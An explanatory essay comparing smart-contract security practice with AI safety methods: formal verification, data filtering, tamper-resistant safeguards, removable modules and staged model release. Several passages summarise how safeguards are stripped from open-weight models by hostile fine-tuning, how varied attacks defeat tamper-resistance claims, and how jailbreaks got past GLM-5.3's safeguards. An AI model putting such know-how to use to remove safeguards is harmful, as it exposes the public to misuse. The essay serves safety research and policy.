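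A bad result also leaves a model's developer with harder choices than a contract's author faces. If an auditor finds WETH's two steps in the wrong order, the author can swap them the same day and publish the corrected contract. If an evaluator finds that people could turn a model into a capable assistant for making biological weapons, the developer can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code. The developer can try to retrain the model, which is expensive and may not work, or offer it only as a hosted service. AISI's researchers consider keeping a high-risk system's weights private a strong defence against many of the dangers of open release, but the public then loses the benefits of having the weights.

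## Can a model be proved safe, as some contracts are proved correct?

Audits and evaluations can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out every violation of an exactly stated property, because a mathematical proof covers all inputs, including those nobody thought to try. Developers have verified some of the most important contracts on Ethereum this way. Researchers can also prove certain facts about neural networks, though the networks are much smaller than a modern chatbot and the facts are much narrower than safety.

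### One rule for a token

A token contract stores a balance for each holder and, separately, the total supply. After every call, the two should agree:

sum of all balances = total supply

If the balances added up to more than the supply, someone would own tokens that the contract had never issued.

As RareSkills' *Certora Invariants* explains, a proof of such a rule has to show that the rule holds at the start and that no function can break it if it held before the call. In a new contract, the supply and every balance are zero. Suppose Alice sends m tokens to Bob. Her balance a becomes a − m, his balance b becomes b + m, and the sum is still a + b. Because the letters stand for any numbers, this algebra covers every transfer between two different people. A full proof does the same for each of the contract's other functions.

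The Certora Prover, a commercial tool, automates much of this work. The developer writes the rule in a special language, and the tool looks for balances and amounts that would break it. Token contracts usually have no function that adds up all the balances, so Certora's *Tracking Sums* defines an extra number that exists only in the proof. This number starts at zero, and whenever the code writes a balance, the Prover adds the new value and subtracts the old one.

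Suppose Alice has 10 tokens out of a supply of 100 and sends 4 to herself. She should still have 10, but if the code makes the textbook mistake of reading both balances before writing either, she ends up with 14.

| Step | Faulty code | Correct code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the sender's balance: 10 | Read the sender's balance: 10 |
| 2 | Read the recipient's balance: 10 | Write the sender's balance: 10 − 4 = 6 |
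| 3 | Write the sender's balance: 10 − 4 = 6 | Read the recipient's balance: 6 |
| 4 | Write the recipient's balance: 10 + 4 = 14 | Write the recipient's balance: 6 + 4 = 10 |

The faulty code's last write replaces the 6 with a 14, so the Prover's running total goes from 100 to 96 and then to 104, while the supply is still 100. The Prover reports that the rule fails and gives a counterexample, a transfer in which the sender and the recipient are the same account. The algebra above doesn't cover this case because it applies only when Alice and Bob are different people.

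### The bZx theft

In September 2020 the lending service bZx lost a little over $8 million, according to The Block's *DeFi protocol bZx attacked once again, lost $8 million*. The published code has a textbook mistake in its transfer function. 昏鸦 (2020), in *DeFi 项目 bZx-iToken 盗币事件分析*, an analysis for the Chinese security company Knownsec, found that the function read both balances before updating either and never checked that the two accounts were different. Knownsec's research laboratory, 知道创宇404实验室, reproduced the error by sending 500 tokens from an account to itself. The account's balance rose by 500, to more than the token's total supply.

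These iTokens were shares in a lending pool, so surplus tokens were claims on other people's deposits. CoinDesk's *DeFi Lender bZx Loses $8M in Third Attack This Year* reports that the attacker exchanged the surplus for cryptocurrency in the pools. A developer, Marc Thalen, had also noticed the flaw and tried to warn bZx while its founders were asleep. He tested it with 100 USDC, each worth about a dollar, and got a claim on 200, according to NewsBTC's *1inch exchange co-founder disputes claims bZx attackers stole 8m*. The attacker returned the money after being identified by bZx.

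*Preventing an $8M attack on Ethereum's bZx deFI platform with property-based testing* (Milo, 2020) points out that two auditing firms had spent 19 person-weeks on the code without finding the misplaced line. Trying to prove the sum rule would have exposed it. A fuzzer that checked the same rule would probably have found it too, because it only had to pick one account as both sender and recipient. Much of the benefit of formal verification comes from writing the rule down.

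### Proofs about deployed contracts

A proof about a contract needs an exact description of the machine that runs it. Researchers have written one, called KEVM, in the K framework, a system for defining programming languages precisely. *Formal and Executable Semantics of the Ethereum Virtual Machine in Dafny* (2023) provides another in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. These descriptions let people reason about a contract's bytecode, the compiled instructions that Ethereum's nodes run.

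The Ethereum deposit contract has had several such proofs. New validators pay their collateral into it, and it keeps a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list of deposits. Recomputing the fingerprint from the full list after every deposit would be expensive, so the contract saves a few intermediate results and updates those. It isn't obvious that this always gives the right fingerprint, but *Verification of the Incremental Merkle Tree Algorithm with Dafny* (2021) proves that it does. An earlier project had analysed the contract down to its bytecode. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (Baek, 2026) reports that the contract had accepted about 2.57 million deposits by October 2026.

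Baek's project covers eight deployed contracts, including WETH, which held about 2.16 million ether that month. One of its results is that WETH's balances never add up to more than its ether, provided that this was true at the start and that certain cryptographic hashes do not collide. But a contract that rejects every call also satisfies that rule, as does one that takes in money and never pays it out. Baek therefore also proved that an ordinary holder can withdraw, and calculated the exact amount of gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. For a tiny withdrawal that empties the holder's balance, the figures are:

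21,204 for the transaction + 13,940 to run the code − 4,800 refunded = 30,344

The general formula matched all 3,748 real withdrawals that Baek could compare with it in a stretch of 30,000 blocks. Baek has not shown that the live contract meets the proof's starting condition. Showing this would require a complete list of everything the contract has stored since 2017.

AI agents wrote these proofs in fifteen days under Baek's direction. They built on existing software, so fifteen days understates the total effort, but one person could hardly have written so much in that time. Nobody has to trust the agents, because a proof checker called Lean verifies each step. But Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one that users need. According to Baek, this check was the bottleneck, and a counterexample showed that one of the project's earlier assumptions was false.

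### What a proof leaves open

Specifications can be wrong. A plausible rule in Certora's *ERC20 Example* requires a transfer to lower the sender's balance and raise the recipient's by the same amount. The Prover rejects a correct contract under this rule, because someone who sends tokens to themselves ends up with the same balance. That mistake does little damage, since the failed proof reveals it. A rule that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed on a faulty contract. For example, a contract that let anyone move Alice's tokens to their own account would still satisfy a rule that balances must add up to the total supply.

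A proof's assumptions can also be false. In July 2023 attackers took tens of millions of dollars from several pools on Curve, an exchange on Ethereum. The source code specified one shared lock for several functions, but some versions of the compiler, which translates source code into bytecode, gave each function its own lock. An attacker could therefore enter one function while another was still running. Baek notes that a proof about the source code would have missed this if it assumed the compiler was correct.

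Proofs about bytecode avoid that problem but still depend on other contracts. Baek's result about the value of shares in Uniswap, another exchange, assumes that the tokens it trades respond as expected. Similarly, a lending contract might be proved never to lend more than 80 percent of the collateral's value at the reported price, but it will still lose money if someone can make a worthless token appear expensive. A proof that only the owner can withdraw also remains true when a thief has the owner's key, but it doesn't stop the thief from withdrawing the money.

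### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers who verify neural networks usually prove that small changes to an input do not change the answer. For a network f that sorts images into classes, an image x and a small distance ε, the property is:

for every x′ within distance ε of x, f(x′) gives the same class as f(x)

Distance usually means the largest change to any single number in the input. In one standard test, each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image may go up or down by one step out of 255. Even if only whole steps count, that allows up to 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits, which is far too many to test one by one.

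Verification tools instead calculate with ranges. Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. It computes a "cat" score of 2a − b and a "dog" score of a, and picks the higher one. The cat score is between 0.5 and 1.1, and the dog score is between 0.4 and 0.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which score is higher. But the cat score minus the dog score is a − b, which is always at least 0.1, so the answer is always "cat". Good tools track such relationships through many layers, and split the inputs into smaller regions when the ranges are still too wide.

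*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool could solve it by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| Networks | Weights | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
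| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 of 200 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |

The 138 million figure is impressive, but it overstates what the tools can do, since some of the VGGNet16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, seem harder to verify. The competition's designers had to shrink theirs to two or three layers. The winning tool solved all 200 of the transformer problems and the second-best only 123, but the perfect score should be treated with some caution. The designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a wrong claim of proof might have gone unnoticed, and the winner gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

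gpt-oss-120b has more than 800 times as many weights as VGGNet16. The sentence classifiers are the closest thing in the competition to a safety test for a chatbot. They detect, for example, when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine. But a separate, much larger model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs don't cover that model. The best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 problems, so in most cases the property being checked was false.

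Models that process text are harder still to verify. A vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^50 different ten-fragment messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every message. Tools that examine the weights avoid this limit, but they need a way to check many messages at once. For images, the distance ε provides one. Distance is less useful for text, because a small change, such as adding "not", can reverse the meaning.

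The tools are improving, and AI is helping here too. Vibecheck's developers built it with Claude Code in two months, and it finished second in the competition with no wrong answers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of weights. It also notes that nobody yet has provable guarantees for the methods used to train models to refuse harmful requests.

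### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should provide guarantees about what those systems will do in the world, and that testing is not enough. OpenAI's staff and outside experts spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but failures became rare once engineers understood the theory better.

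Their approach needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, and a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The result might be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than an absolute proof. The verifier can use several rival world models when nobody knows which is right.

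The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes verifying code extracted from a huge network instead of verifying the network directly. Researchers trained a network to add numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into Python code, and proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example but thinks the method can go further. The speaker also wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling drugs without them. The method works well for addition because a short program can replace the network, but it is much less clear that any readable program could replace a chatbot.

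Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for a proof to use, and that even with such rules, data about the starting conditions would be too poor. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, says that modelling the human body well enough would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker welcomes verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety, partly because a restricted system could not compete with a generally capable one.

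Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model that covers every effect relevant to the specification and makes cautious assumptions where knowledge is missing, but they don't require a complete model of the world. This seems achievable for a system that controls one machine in a factory, but looks far from achievable for a chatbot. To limit the risk that the chatbot helps someone make a pathogen, the world model would have to cover the relevant biology and what each reader might do with an answer. If it treated every unknown as dangerous, it would rule out most useful answers. AI is making proofs easier to produce, but that does not supply the missing facts about biology.

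### Nobody has a formula for "harmless"

The rule for a token fits on one line, and its users have no reason to disagree about it. "Harmless" is harder to define, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads could help a nurse or an attacker, depending on who reads it and what they do next. People also disagree about which risks are worth taking. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally and say that society should ideally set the criteria through collective deliberation. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) offers a method for limiting the probability of harm but doesn't define harm, requiring only that it either happens or doesn't.

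Developers can instead choose a narrower property to prove, such as that a small classifier flags every sentence within a certain region. The designers of the sentence problems in VNN-COMP suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. That could be useful on a hosted service, although the proof would cover only the classifier's decisions about that region, not the larger model's answers.

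### A proof covers one set of weights

Even a perfect specification would not solve the problem of modification. In the tiny network above, the cat score was 2a − b and the answer was always "cat". If someone changes the 2 to a 1, the cat score becomes a − b, which is always lower than the dog score of a, so the answer is now always "dog" and the old proof no longer applies. Fine-tuning can change billions of such numbers at once.

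Some tools can account for changes to the weights as well as the input. According to Ladner and colleagues, the latest version of NNV, one of the tools in the competition, does this. Such a proof covers every set of weights within a certain distance of the original, but whoever fine-tunes the model decides how far the weights move. No useful proof could cover every possible change, because anyone with the file can replace all its numbers with those of a harmful model of the same design.

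Contracts are easier in this respect because Ethereum keeps their code fixed. One contract in Baek's project handles validators' requests to withdraw their ether, and the proof shows that no later transaction can remove its code. The operator of a hosted model could get a similar benefit by continuing to run the exact weights that were verified. With open weights, a proof helps people who want the original model. A hospital could check that its copy of an image classifier matches the verified file and then rely on the proof, but it would need a new proof if it fine-tuned the classifier on its own scans.

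## Can safeguards be built in so that they last?

Contract developers use proofs and audits to look for flaws in existing code. They also keep the unchangeable part of a contract small, take common functions from well-tested libraries, and leave out functions that someone could abuse. WETH, for example, has no admin key that could be stolen. Some AI researchers are trying something similar by keeping models from learning dangerous subjects, so that a person who trains away a model's refusals gains much less.

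### A small core with add-ons

Uniswap is an exchange where people trade tokens against shared pools. In its fourth version, a single contract, the PoolManager, holds all the pools. Composable Security's *Uniswap Foundation Grant* lists this version as non-upgradeable, so its rules, which are fairly few, have to be right from the start. One rule is that all debts must be settled within the transaction. If Alice trades 1 ETH for 2,000 USDC, the PoolManager records that she owes it 1 ETH and that it owes her 2,000 USDC. If either debt remains at the end, the whole transaction fails.

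The core relies on the contracts around it for other functions. A price can change between when Alice sends her order and when it goes through, so traders usually set a worst acceptable price. OpenZeppelin (2024), a security company that audited the core, noted that the core doesn't enforce this limit and relies on the surrounding contracts to do so. In a separate audit, OpenZeppelin described two of those contracts as non-upgradeable and ownerless.

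Developers who want more features can attach a hook, a separate contract that runs its own code before or after a trade. According to Trail of Bits' *Building secure Uniswap v4 hooks* (2026), two projects that used hooks, Cork and Bunni, together lost more than $20 million in 2025. Both losses came from flaws in the projects' own code, not in the core. Cork's code acted on data from a source it should not have trusted. Bunni's code had a rounding error in its bookkeeping. The thief's transactions all passed the PoolManager's settlement check because that check does not cover a hook's internal records.

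Libraries help with the parts that every project needs. Hook developers can build on BaseHook, a ready-made contract that rejects calls from anyone except the PoolManager. OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* reports that the Uniswap Foundation also paid for a wider library of hook code. But a library cannot supply the code that is new to a project, and according to Uniswap's documentation, non-standard mathematics is one of the most frequent sources of severe thefts.

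### Leaving knowledge out of a model

The nearest equivalent of a missing function is missing knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that knew little about biological threats. They worked with a stand-in, knowledge that is related to such threats but fairly harmless in itself. Their filter works as follows:

1. An AI model reads about 24,000 documents on the unwanted subjects and draws up a list of technical terms.
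2. A simple text search looks for those terms in every training document. More than 90 percent of the documents contain too few of them to raise concern and go straight into the training set.
3. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts have labelled, scores the remaining documents. The developer discards those that score above a threshold.
4. The developer trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

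The text search takes little computing and the small model processes only a fraction of the documents, so filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the strictest version, they skipped the third step and discarded everything the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of training.

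A filter like this throws away a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that it catches 98 percent of the documents it should remove, but that only 44 percent of the documents it removes are ones it should. For every 100 documents it should remove, it therefore removes 98 and about 125 others.

That waste did not noticeably hurt the models' ordinary abilities. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as one trained on everything. On the unwanted subjects, they did no better than chance when the researchers scored each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on multiple-choice questions, where a model can sometimes guess by comparing the options. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues had to remove many of its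 questions.

### How much hostile training did the models withstand?

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, covering about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models protected only after pre-training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

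Ten thousand steps is still not very much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing this safeguard would now cost less than $100 in computing, if the attacker already had suitable training data.

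Obtaining the missing material may be a bigger obstacle to retraining a filtered model than the computing. The harmless stand-in documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and collecting truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. How long filtering remains effective therefore depends largely on how hard the missing knowledge is to find elsewhere.

Maiwald and colleagues examined a case where the data to remove is easy to find. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, and most of the relevant data is public. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins. Further training restored nearly all of the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model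 size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. These tests measured skill at prediction, and nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into a risk of harm.

### Supplying what the model never learned

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a particular scientific abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. This is a serious gap because many AI systems now search the web and read what they find. Hooks pose a similar problem, since the core can be sound while something attached to it brings the danger back.

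Adding circuit breaking to filtering made models bad at using the supplied text, but none of the defences withstood hostile training combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried teaching a model false facts about the unwanted subjects, with no clear benefit. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that giving a model a document may add little danger, since someone who can find the document can also read it without the model's help. This is true of a simple fact but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and how to combine it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than novices do. A model that knows a subject may likewise use a search tool better than one that doesn't, and if so, filtering would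 still help. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

### Why did filtering do so little for gpt-oss?

OpenAI also filtered the biology data for gpt-oss, but the effect was hard to detect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without the same reduction in biology data. After they trained away both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini. They concluded that filtering had brought no easy safety improvements. They also suggested, as a possible consolation, that an attacker might gain little by restoring the missing data.

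The two results probably differ in part because the two teams removed different amounts of data. OpenAI removed some hazardous material but only cut several biology datasets roughly in half, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything hazardous. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the Spanish filtered out. When the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the models learned noticeably more Spanish. Similarly, half of a large collection of biology papers is probably enough to learn most of what the whole collection teaches. The gpt-oss comparison is also loose, because the two models may have differed in other ways.

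Missed passages can be very short. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, hiding a few hazardous words and keeping the rest of the page. They used medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. Filtering tokens removed as much medical knowledge as filtering documents did, and preserved more knowledge of biology.

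Larger models learn more from fewer examples, so one might expect them to make better use of whatever a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the filtered model's level in medicine:

| Filter, in the largest model tested | Computing an unfiltered model would need |
|---|---|
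| Whole documents | About 1/30 |
| Individual tokens | About 1/7,000 |

The protein models showed the same trend. This is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and gpt-oss-120b has about 65 times as many.

### Subjects that a filter can't separate

Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Models trained without toxic text, for example, are not reliably harder to turn toxic, and some were easier. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge because a scientific procedure requires precise facts, which appear in a small share of documents. A model needs no special facts to be insulting, and may even need some examples of insults to learn what to avoid. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has also failed for some niche scientific topics.

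Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, their token-filtered models learned to refuse more readily than the unfiltered one. This suggests that a model can be ignorant of a subject and still recognise requests it should refuse.

Safeguards are harder to build in for cybersecurity because attack and defence use much the same knowledge. To repair a contract like Bunni's, a developer has to understand how a thief could exploit the rounding error, and a model needs the same information to help. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Removing every document about security flaws would probably make a model worse at writing safe code, which would harm many more people than it protected. It also might not stop a capable attacker, since gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses that any developer would want to fix.

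### Training a model to resist changes

Filtering has to happen before the expensive part of training. A developer with a finished model would prefer a treatment that makes its safeguards hard to remove, a goal researchers call tamper resistance. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more effort.

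The second half of that definition needs a number. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. A claim about a model's safeguards should likewise state what kind of attack it covers and how much of it. The comparison makes models look safer than they are in one respect, because a burglar has to open every safe separately, while anyone can copy a model once someone has removed its safeguards.

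*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one of the best-known methods. The method first disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, then simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks stop working. Its developers tried 28 attacks and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of training meant to remove the safeguards. RepNoise is another method, and its developers reported that their model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

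Qi and colleagues tested the published versions of both models, mostly against the kinds of attack that the developers had said the models could withstand. Small changes to the attacks made both defences fail. In some cases, repeating almost the same attack several times was enough, because the outcome varied by chance. An attacker needs only one success, so surviving a single run of each attack is very weak evidence that a defence works. They also found that methods meant to erase knowledge often leave it in the model, where it is easy to recover, and that a low score on a standard test doesn't always mean the knowledge is gone.

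These results are from 2024, but the gap between claims and outside tests has not closed. Casper and colleagues write that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to remove thoroughly once a model has learned them.

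The 10,000-step figure for filtering also comes from the team that built the models, so it deserves some of the same caution. But other teams, working on different subjects, have also found filtering much harder to undo than erasing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford put the advantage at about ten times.

### Removing part of a model before release

Filtering deprives everyone, including vaccine researchers, of the missing knowledge. It also requires somebody to label the data correctly. Two newer methods let the model learn the hazardous subject but confine that knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove.

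Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the model's weights for hazardous knowledge. When the model trains on a document labelled as hazardous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on clearly harmless text, it runs without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. They tested the method on a model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject, and measured how much biology text it took to restore the lost knowledge.

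| Method | Text needed to restore the knowledge |
|---|---|
| Erasing it after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Zeroing the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The new method was as hard to undo as strict filtering and did less damage to what the model knew about other subjects. It needed about 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

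In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add several small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. A paper on virology passes through both the main network and the virology module. The module always learns from the paper, while the main network learns from it only about half the time. The developer can later remove any combination of modules. With four modules, one training run can provide 16 versions of a model, each of which would otherwise need its own filtered dataset and training run.

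The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module had about the same effect as never training on its subject, including in models of up to 5 billion weights. When half the documents had no labels, the method worked clearly better than filtering. With the modules removed, the model did only as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model that had completed 60 percent of its training, compared with 85 percent for filtering. This is probably because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers.

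Sixty percent is still a good deal of knowledge, though some of it is probably general skill with language, which helps with any subject. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text. For cybersecurity that text was research papers, so the result does not show whether a model could break into a computer. They tested only a limited amount of hostile training and expect that much more of it would partly restore the knowledge, as it does with filtered models. They also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which almost every released model goes through.

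They suggest that a developer could publish a model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete version to trusted users, such as a virologist working under supervision. The developer would have to guard the withheld modules well because, like any other weights, they could not be recalled if someone stole and published them.

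## Can release happen in steps, so that early mistakes stay small?

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can reduce the harm from a mistake, and so can limiting how many people or how much money depends on something new. Smart contract teams often launch with strict limits and relax them over months. AI developers have begun to release powerful models in steps too, but most of their limits stop working at the last step, when they publish the weights.

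### How contract teams limit early losses

A team usually begins on a test network, a separate version of Ethereum whose ether is worth nothing. Mistakes there cost nobody any money, but thieves also have little reason to look for them, so a month without an attack is only weak evidence that a contract is safe.

On the real network, the team can store a list of approved addresses in the contract and turn everyone else away. It can also cap deposits. The deposit function then accepts a payment only if this is true:

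amount already held + new deposit ≤ cap

The team raises the cap as its confidence grows, and gives up its admin keys only after going long enough without an incident. Aztec Labs instead gave up its keys in the same month it installed new code.

The Raiden Network, a system for making quick payments outside the main blockchain, launched in December 2018 with limits on deposits. Two people who wanted to pay each other opened a channel, a joint deposit from which they could settle many small payments. The first release accepted only wrapped ether (WETH). With ether at around $110, each person could put at most 0.075 WETH (about $8) into a channel, and all the channels together could hold at most 250 WETH (about $27,500). Someone with ten channels could lose about $80, but a thief who emptied the whole contract would have got no more than about $27,500. The flaw in Euler, which had no such limit,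 cost about $197 million.

A cap doesn't fully limit losses. It limits the number of tokens, so the amount of money at risk can still grow if their price rises. If the cap applies to the current balance and people keep depositing after a theft, a thief can steal again. Users also often give a contract permission to take tokens from their accounts, and a flaw might let a thief use that permission to take tokens that never counted towards the cap.

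A low cap also makes the trial less informative. Surviving three months with $27,500 in it doesn't prove that a contract would survive with $27 million, because few skilled thieves would spend weeks on the smaller sum. That is a good reason to raise a cap gradually instead of removing it all at once.

### From GPT-2 to a gradient of release

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million weights followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how well software could detect it. OpenAI said it had seen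 no strong evidence of misuse.

Each step limited how capable a model people could download. If the smallest version had proved harmful, its poor writing would have limited the damage, although OpenAI could not have recalled it. The delay could keep the full-size model from the public only until someone else trained one. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy, which they had trained for about $50,000.

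Irene Solaiman, who worked on the GPT-2 release, later described a gradient from fully closed to fully open systems, with gradual release, access through a website, access through a programming interface, and downloadable weights in between. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) adds that not everyone can use a model that has been made available. The chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, cost at least $200,000, an expense that users avoid if they can reach the model through a programming interface.

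### GLM-5.3: partners first, weights last

When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks. The company had trained the model to find security flaws in software, but the model had also become much better at exploiting them. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI wrote that these abilities had developed faster than it expected. On ExploitBench, which tests how well a model exploits flaws, Z.AI reported a score of 54.4 percent, up from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, scored 78.0 percent, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters.

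Z.AI planned to let selected security partners test the model first, then widen hosted access, and release the weights last. It also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. The first two stages seem to have overlapped, since *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service, which started at $18 a month, could use the model from launch.

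Early access can give defenders time to repair their software. By launch day, Z.AI had listed 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 software projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them were critical or high in severity. But getting everyone to install a repair takes longer than finding the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days before publishing the details. Z.AI put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, 14 days after the announcement.

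Several outside assessments came out after that. On 17 September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI. A month later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) described tests by the security company Irregular in which the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Irregular had not seen an openly available model do better.

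A longer partner stage could have produced these findings while Z.AI was still able to act on them. They might not have changed its decision, though. Z.AI had delayed the weights because it already knew the model was unusually good at hacking, and anyone who has the weights can train refusals away in any case. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. That makes the delay a useful precedent even if it was too short.

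### What should each stage find out?

In July 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a more detailed sequence that includes hosted fine-tuning, a service it sells. Although the proposal suits its business, hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate stage because the provider can see some of what people do when they can modify a model, and can still cut off their access.

The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. The last column below lists possible answers, inferred from the company's account of what the stages are for.

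| Stage | What it can reveal | A reason not to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders use the hosted model | Which weaknesses it finds in real systems | Many serious weaknesses remain unrepaired |
| Vetted defenders fine-tune it | Whether it can be made into a good defensive tool | Attackers would gain much more from fine-tuning than defenders |
| Vetted safety researchers examine the weights | How easily safeguards come off, and what the model can do without them | The altered model gives substantial new help with serious harm |
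| The public uses a monitored version | What kinds of misuse people attempt | Only the operator's monitoring and filters are preventing serious harm |

If a hosted model causes no serious harm for three months, its safeguards may be the reason, and some of them will disappear when the developer publishes the weights. Attempts at misuse that the operator blocked are therefore better evidence about an open release than the harm that occurred. Even those attempts may understate the danger, because a careful criminal can wait for the weights instead of using a monitored service, just as a thief can wait for a contract's cap to rise.

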